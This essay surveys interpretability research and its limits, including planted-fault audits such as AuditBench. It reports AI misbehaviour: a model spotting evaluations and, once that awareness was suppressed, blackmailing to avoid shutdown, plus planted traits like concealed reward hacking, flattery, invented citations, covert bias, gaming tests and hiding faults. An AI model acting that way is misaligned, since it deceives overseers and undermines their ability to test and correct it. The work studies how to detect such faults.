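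Another experiment weakened confidence in predictions based on behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and in 71% of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Removing the vectors may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail a real person. Still, the lack of blackmail in the original runs was weaker evidence of good behaviour outside tests than it had seemed.

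## Do surprises show progress or ignorance?

Two people can accept the same finding, such as Claude's choice of a rhyme before it wrote the line, and draw opposite lessons about how well researchers understand language models. The case for progress is:

1. Researchers used their methods to find something true that nobody had expected.
2. The same methods will lead to more such findings.
3. Understanding is therefore growing towards the level people need.

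The case for ignorance is:

1. Experts were badly wrong about a mechanism they had studied.
2. They probably understand the parts they have not studied no better.
3. Claims about the whole model therefore deserve less trust.

A surprising finding could show both progress and ignorance, since a team can learn a lot about how a model writes rhymes while discovering that it was too confident about everything else. But the argument for each conclusion relies on premises that no single finding can establish.

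### Whether understanding is growing fast enough

The best findings do seem to be true. When researchers replaced a planned rhyme, or swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's output usually changed as predicted. Some of the findings were also partly expected. Nanda had already suspected that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke remarks that a model as capable as GPT-4 could hardly have managed without some ability to plan. Goedecke still became more confident in the field, having started from the view that "we don't know anything" about what happens inside a network. Any well-tested mechanism gives someone with that view more reason to raise their confidence than someone who already assumed that the methods work.

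The methods will probably lead to more findings, since researchers have kept discovering meaningful features as their lists of features have grown longer. But they could go on for years without making the discoveries they need, because autoencoders find common concepts most easily and a dangerous behaviour may depend on rare ones.

The conclusion also depends on how fast understanding is growing and how much of it people need. Suppose a company must explain 80% of a model's mechanisms before it can make a decision, and coverage rose from 2% to 4% last year. The company will wait another 38 years if coverage keeps rising by two percentage points a year, but a little over four if it doubles every year. One surprising discovery could occur at either pace.

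Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei wrote that researchers seemed close to a breakthrough, citing recent work on circuits and an exercise in which teams found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model. The essay compares the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic's goal was to get to the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

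Amodei also accepts much of the case that surprises show ignorance, including that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts in a model. He warns that AI might become extremely powerful before anyone can examine it properly, and argues that this ignorance is a reason to invest in interpretability.

The deadline is now between a few weeks and a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, doesn't mention the goal. It reports that evidence from interpretability appears in all the company's recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In the same update, Anthropic retired a broader alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals work best. So the company uses interpretability much more routinely than before, but that doesn't show that interpretability detects most problems.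 Checking that would require a list of problems and the share of them that the methods find.

### What kind of mistake the experts made

Researchers guessed that Claude improvised its rhymes, then corrected the guess after studying the mechanism. The case for ignorance starts with experts who were wrong about a mechanism they had already studied, so it doesn't fit this result very well. The researchers' mistake shows that intuitions about models are unreliable, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's intuitions about the parts nobody has examined, but it isn't evidence that accounts based on careful study are wrong.

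Mistakes that a study fails to catch are more worrying. The feature that seemed to respond to all words starting with S is one example. Barez and colleagues describe another, involving small networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how these networks work. A second group argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third group showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 paper, told 80,000 Hours that its idea was roughly right but missed important details. If specialists needed three attempts to explain a small network, a first account of a mechanism in a large one probably has gaps too.

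In the same interview, Nanda discussed a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, it gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had changed a fact the model used in its reasoning. Later work found that if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer Rome. The edit may have drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. The original result was real, but using such an edit to delete dangerous knowledge might only hide it.

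Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think this is the usual pattern. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that interpretability findings have repeatedly caused excitement but none has held up over time. In one example, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but responded to quite different sentences when researchers switched to another collection of text. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

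Hendrycks and Hiscott also offer a reason to expect such failures. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, but a person can only take in a short explanation. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would prefer to study models at a higher level, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

Their list includes only disappointments, so it can't show how often findings fail. "None" is also too strong, because the account of curve detectors has held up well and researchers have replicated the main J-space results on another company's model. But the argument about unusual cases doesn't depend on the failure rate. An account can be accurate for 99% of inputs, hold up in every replication and still be useless for predicting the remaining 1%.

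Experts almost certainly understand the unstudied parts of a model less well than the studied parts, since nobody has looked at them. It is harder to establish how far one error should reduce trust in experts' other estimates. That depends on whether the errors share a cause and on how researchers chose which result to report, as the example of the strangest mechanism out of fifty showed. Few researchers claim to understand a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. The case for ignorance therefore applies mainly to people who infer from such partial work that a model contains nothing dangerous.

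### Why DeepMind's team chose measurable tasks

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by making their reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active features. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team learned little from this in the first half of the year, because nobody knew what a somewhat better reconstruction would let them do. The team then began testing autoencoders on tasks with results anyone could measure.

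One task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025, was to recognise when a user wants something harmful. The researchers made this difficult with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a character. They also included innocent requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. They trained classifiers on some of these tricks and tested them on others.

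The team expected autoencoders to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in the training examples. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should ignore those patterns and handle new tricks better.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features fit them and handled similar new examples well, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar tricks, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information needed for the task.

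This result surprised the team, and the surprise was evidence against the method, because the team would have counted a win as evidence for it. But the test had limits. The autoencoders had helped the researchers find and remove misleading patterns in the data, which probably made the ordinary probe look better. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts in the model, in which case an autoencoder could work properly without having a feature for it.

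Smith and colleagues changed direction partly because of this result and partly because other groups had got similarly poor results with autoencoders on other tasks. They reasoned that if the method were a great advance, it would be easier to find tasks where it beat simpler ones. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several apparent successes. A post about that research, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative to compare with, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

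DeepMind's team gave autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them. Nanda now considers them good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple tools for detecting a concept researchers already have in mind. This fits the results on planning and addition, where researchers were looking for an explanation they didn't yet have. It also means that a method's surprising discoveries are weak evidence of how well it would detect a known danger.

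Nanda has given up on reaching a near-complete understanding of models. The new approach is to pick a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. Nanda's favourite example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed perfectly behaved in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations for "you're in a test" and its activations for a conversation with a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations. This let them test the model more realistically without understanding most of its other internal workings.

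### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to this change of direction in December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical shortcuts to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small clue that can mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program while it runs, can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

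Gao therefore sees a surprise that exposes false assumptions as a benefit of looking closely. But Gao doesn't claim that researchers are near full understanding. In one demanding test, researchers write explanations of when features are active, use them to predict the activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are complete, the model should perform as well as before. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

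Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, whereas Gao's team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits. Researchers can therefore build a small model that they understand much better, but they haven't yet shown that they can understand a commercial one. Gao thinks they can extend the approach.

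A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because no one can answer even one question about a model with certainty without knowing enough about the rest of the model to rule out hidden structure that would change the answer. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, since it might lead to useful tools and apply to future models. Gao accepts that the goal may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

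The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts makes a similar case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without despairing. He also lists cases in which studying a network's internals helped researchers build a better one. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to design one that outperformed the best at the time. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that fewer than 150 people probably work on the subject full-time, so slow progress may partly reflect a lack of effort. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that view.

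Potts was less positive about safety and could not name a clear success. In 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. The slightly later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests is a better candidate for a success, but it relied on a simple subtraction, not on the detailed understanding that Gao hopes for.

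### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Some of this disagreement disappears once people say what they want the understanding for. A mechanic who finds a leaking brake pipe has learned something important even if they have not looked at the rest of the car, but they would have to check much more to certify the car as safe.

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team would recognise it on sight. By the same calculation as for attribution graphs, the probability is still 7.2% after the team finds nothing.

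The first column of results below repeats this calculation for higher coverage. The other two are for a different, hypothetical model with ten separate faults in random places.

| Share of the model examined | Chance of a deception circuit after finding none | Chance of finding at least one of ten faults | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 97% | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 90% | 1.1% | almost 100% | 35% |
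| 99% | 0.1% | almost 100% | 90% |

A team with 30% coverage would almost certainly find some faults in the faulty model and miss others. Finding a few faults is therefore poor evidence that a method would catch them all. The table also overstates the chance of finding faults, because researchers don't always recognise a fault when they see one, and a rare or deliberately hidden fault is more likely than average to be in the part they haven't examined.

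Barez and colleagues regard false confidence based on partial understanding as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. They imagine a safety team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to harmful behaviour, finds no cause for concern and declares the model safer. But a feature with a harmless description could still contribute to deception. Many methods also examine a more readable stand-in for the model, which may lack mechanisms present in the original. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores, instead of saying that none exists.

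Nanda agrees that interpretability can't guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but doubts that any other method can either. A partial method is still useful if it finds faults that others miss. Suppose a model has a 10% risk of containing a fault, and that behavioural tests miss 40% of faults while an internal search misses 70%. If the two methods fail independently, both miss a fault 28% of the time, and finding nothing with either lowers the risk to 3%. If the internal search finds only faults that the behavioural tests also find, the risk falls to 4.3%, as it would with behavioural tests alone. A company deciding whether to pay for an internal search needs to know how much the faults found by the two methods overlap.

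### Predictions recorded in advance

It would be easier to judge whether surprises show progress or ignorance if researchers recorded their expectations before each experiment. Smith and colleagues explained why they had hoped autoencoders would do well, but they published that hypothesis with the results, so readers can't tell how confident they had been.

Recorded predictions can also show whether looking inside a model helps. The hypothetical team could use its account of the thirty components to forecast whether the model will close the quotation in each of 20 difficult prompts. A colleague who has only read the model's past answers would forecast the same 20 cases. Both would give probabilities and seal them before anyone runs the model.

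The Brier score is a common way to compare such forecasts. For each prompt, it takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, and squares it. The average is zero for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%. Suppose the team gives 80% to one outcome for every prompt and is right 16 times. Its score is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

If the colleague gives 60% each time and is right 12 times, their score is 0.24. The difference of 0.08 measures what the team gained by looking inside the model. With only 20 prompts, four extra correct forecasts could well be luck, so a serious test would need hundreds. The prompts should also include situations unlike those the team has studied. Otherwise, an account that merely summarises past behaviour could do just as well.

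*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes scoring interpretability methods in much this way, in four settings of increasing difficulty. In its pilot on a small Google model, a probe of the activations did no better than chance on unfamiliar questions, while forecasts based on the model's behaviour remained good. DeepMind's ordinary probe, by contrast, had performed very well on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The value of examining a model's internals evidently varies by task, so a good score on one task doesn't establish that a method provides understanding in general.

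### Blind audits of models with planted faults

In a blind audit, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first group knows the right answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit, the one that encouraged Amodei, in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers used in training, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one team with a sparse autoencoder won very quickly, because its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. Those colleagues then formed their own team and did less well. The audit showed that people can uncover a hidden aim and that an autoencoder can help. But it involved only one fault and four teams, and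 nobody can repeat an audit with investigators who already know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made audits repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours with the ways of planting and hiding them produced 56 models.

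The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always talk to the model under audit, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
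| The model continues plain text, with prompts from a helper AI | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper AI | 53.2% |
| The agent shows the model's answers after shifting its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Shifting activations towards honesty made the results worse, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

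Internal tools did help in some cases. On one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs without extra tools. It succeeded in 8 with an autoencoder, which revealed features for regulation and criticism of government. But two of the tools that only read the model's text raised the number of successes to 15.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A team that tested its tool only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in it.

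Some failures were the investigator's fault. Certain models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder revealed features related to programming contests, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or a human team might have followed up on the clue. An audit therefore measures what a particular investigator finds with a tool, which may be less than the tool could reveal.

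AuditBench tests whether investigators can find faults, but not whether they can rule them out, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. To test that, the benchmark should include models with no planted behaviour, and investigators should estimate how likely each model is to have a fault. Suppose half of the models are faulty and the investigator never raises a false alarm. At the best tool's 58% success rate, a model in which the investigator finds nothing still has a 30% chance of being faulty. At the 22.2% average for the hardest group, the chance is 44%, only slightly below the 50% before the audit.

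Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training may leave obvious traces inside a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out and harder to find. And somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so even a perfect record in such audits wouldn't show that investigators can find kinds of fault nobody has imagined.

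These results fall well short of reliably detecting most problems, the goal Amodei set for 2027. But they date from February 2026, five months before Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, and Anthropic may have better methods than the ones the benchmark tested. Someone could now give the same agent the lens, record a forecast for each group of models and run the audits again. If the agent found many more of the faults in the hardest group, the discovery of J-space would have brought researchers closer to reliable detection. If it still found about a fifth, they would have learned more about how models reason than about how to detect their faults.
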